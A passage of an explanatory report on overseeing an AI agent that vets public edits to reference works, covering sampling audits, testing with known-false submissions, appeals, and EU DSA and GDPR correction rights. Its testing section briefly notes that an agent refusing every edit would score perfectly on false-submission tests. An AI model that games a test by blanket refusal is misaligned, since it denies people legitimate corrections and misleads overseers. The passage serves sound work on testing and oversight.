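Random samples also tend to miss rare, targeted attacks. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 accepted changes are deliberate falsehoods. A sample of 300 has about a 3 percent chance of including at least one, and the operator would have to check roughly 26,000 changes for a 95 percent chance. The ten falsehoods add only 0.01 percentage points to the error rate, so the operator could truthfully report a rate below 1 percent while all of them stayed online. The operator can improve its chances by sampling more of the changes most likely to attract attackers, such as claims about living people.

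### Sending in false submissions

The operator can test for deliberate attacks by having people send in submissions that they know are false. Researchers have tested Wikipedia by adding errors to live articles, but an operator can test its own agent without misleading any readers, if the testers follow some rules:

- They agree with the operator beforehand on the number of tests, the subjects and what counts as a failure.
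- They don't make accusations about real people.
- Software holds back any test change that the agent accepts, so it never reaches the public record or an export.
- They don't put fabricated sources on the open web, where other systems could copy them. The agent's search tool can return private test pages instead.
- They include some true changes, since an agent that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

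The agent shouldn't be able to tell which submissions are tests. If it accepts none of 300 false submissions, the operator can again estimate that the acceptance rate is below about 1 percent, but only for attacks like the ones tested. The testers should therefore keep developing new attacks, including some based on real attacks that got through.

### Who can appeal

Appeals can reveal errors that an audit would miss, because the people affected may know something that neither the agent nor the auditor could find. On large online platforms, appeals often succeed. Kieran Maynard calculates from the platforms' official reports for the second half of 2025 that the platforms that disclosed outcomes fully or partly reversed their original decisions in 39.1 percent of the complaints they decided. This figure doesn't measure the error rate across all decisions, because people mostly appeal the ones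 they think are wrong.

Anyone harmed by an accepted change should be able to appeal, as should the person whose submission the agent refused. They can only do so if they know about the decision. OpenAlex's *Fixing errors Overview* says that OpenAlex's small team gets hundreds of tickets a month and can't respond to all of them, so some submitters may never learn why a correction didn't appear.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

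The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a right to complain about some decisions by online platforms. A platform can let software make the original decision, but not handle the complaint alone. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means," as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

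Husovec (2024) explains in *Fair Moderation Process* that the right doesn't bind small firms. It covers only restrictions on payments, accounts, access to the service and the visibility of a user's content, and only if the platform imposed them because it considered the content illegal or contrary to its terms.

It is unsettled whether a refused edit qualifies. The law, as published by the Council of the EU (2022), defines an online platform as a service that stores information from its users and shares it with the public at their request. This definition fits a site that displays users' reviews better than it fits a database like OpenAlex, which the operator compiles itself and whose users send corrections as private tickets. Grokipedia is in between, because it shows readers' suggestions publicly but Grok writes the changes into the articles.

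Even on a service that is clearly a platform, the operator could argue that it restricted nothing, because the edit was never visible. The submitter could reply that refusing to publish an edit restricts its visibility completely. Husovec expects the meaning of "visibility" to cause major difficulties for courts and regulators.

The reason for the refusal also matters. If the operator's terms require a reliable source, an edit without one arguably breaks them. If the agent isn't convinced the edit is true, the refusal looks more like an editorial judgment, which the law doesn't mention.

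The nearest guidance concerns Wikipedia and comes from ADR Center, a certified body that settles disputes under the law. Its *ODS Service* says that ADR Center can review decisions by the Wikimedia Foundation but not edits decided by the community. A gatekeeper agent acts for the operator, so the operator probably couldn't use this distinction to avoid review. Platforms and dispute bodies disagree about the scope of Article 20 even for ordinary account suspensions. In May 2026 the ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* asked regulators to settle this disagreement.

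Someone who believes an entry is illegal, for example because it is defamatory, may do better to file a formal notice of illegal content than to suggest an edit. Husovec explains that a person whose notice fails can use the same complaint system. But the right to complain applies to information that users provided, so it may not cover a false statement that the operator's own model wrote.

### The right to correct personal data

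Article 16 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to have inaccurate personal data about themselves corrected "without undue delay," whether or not the service is an online platform and regardless of why an agent refused an edit. The right covers facts, not opinions, according to PANELFIT's *Right to Rectification*. A person could use it to correct a false birth date or an invented criminal charge, but not to remove a critic's low opinion of their work.

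Only the person described in an entry has the right to correction under Article 16, so having an edit refused doesn't give an editor that right. Virginia Belmont could not have used it on her own behalf to correct Charlie Savage's entry, and nobody could use it to correct a book's publication year. If the law applies to the operator, the person described can make a separate request, whatever the agent decided about the edit. Article 16 doesn't require a human to decide that request.

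How far the right applies to reference works is also unsettled. The GDPR requires EU countries to make exceptions where needed to protect journalism and academic expression, and an encyclopedia might qualify in one country but not in another.

When an operator corrects personal data, Article 19 requires it to tell each recipient of the data about the correction, as Legiscope, a compliance company, notes. The law excuses the operator if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. An operator that lets anyone download its database without registering may not know who the recipients are.
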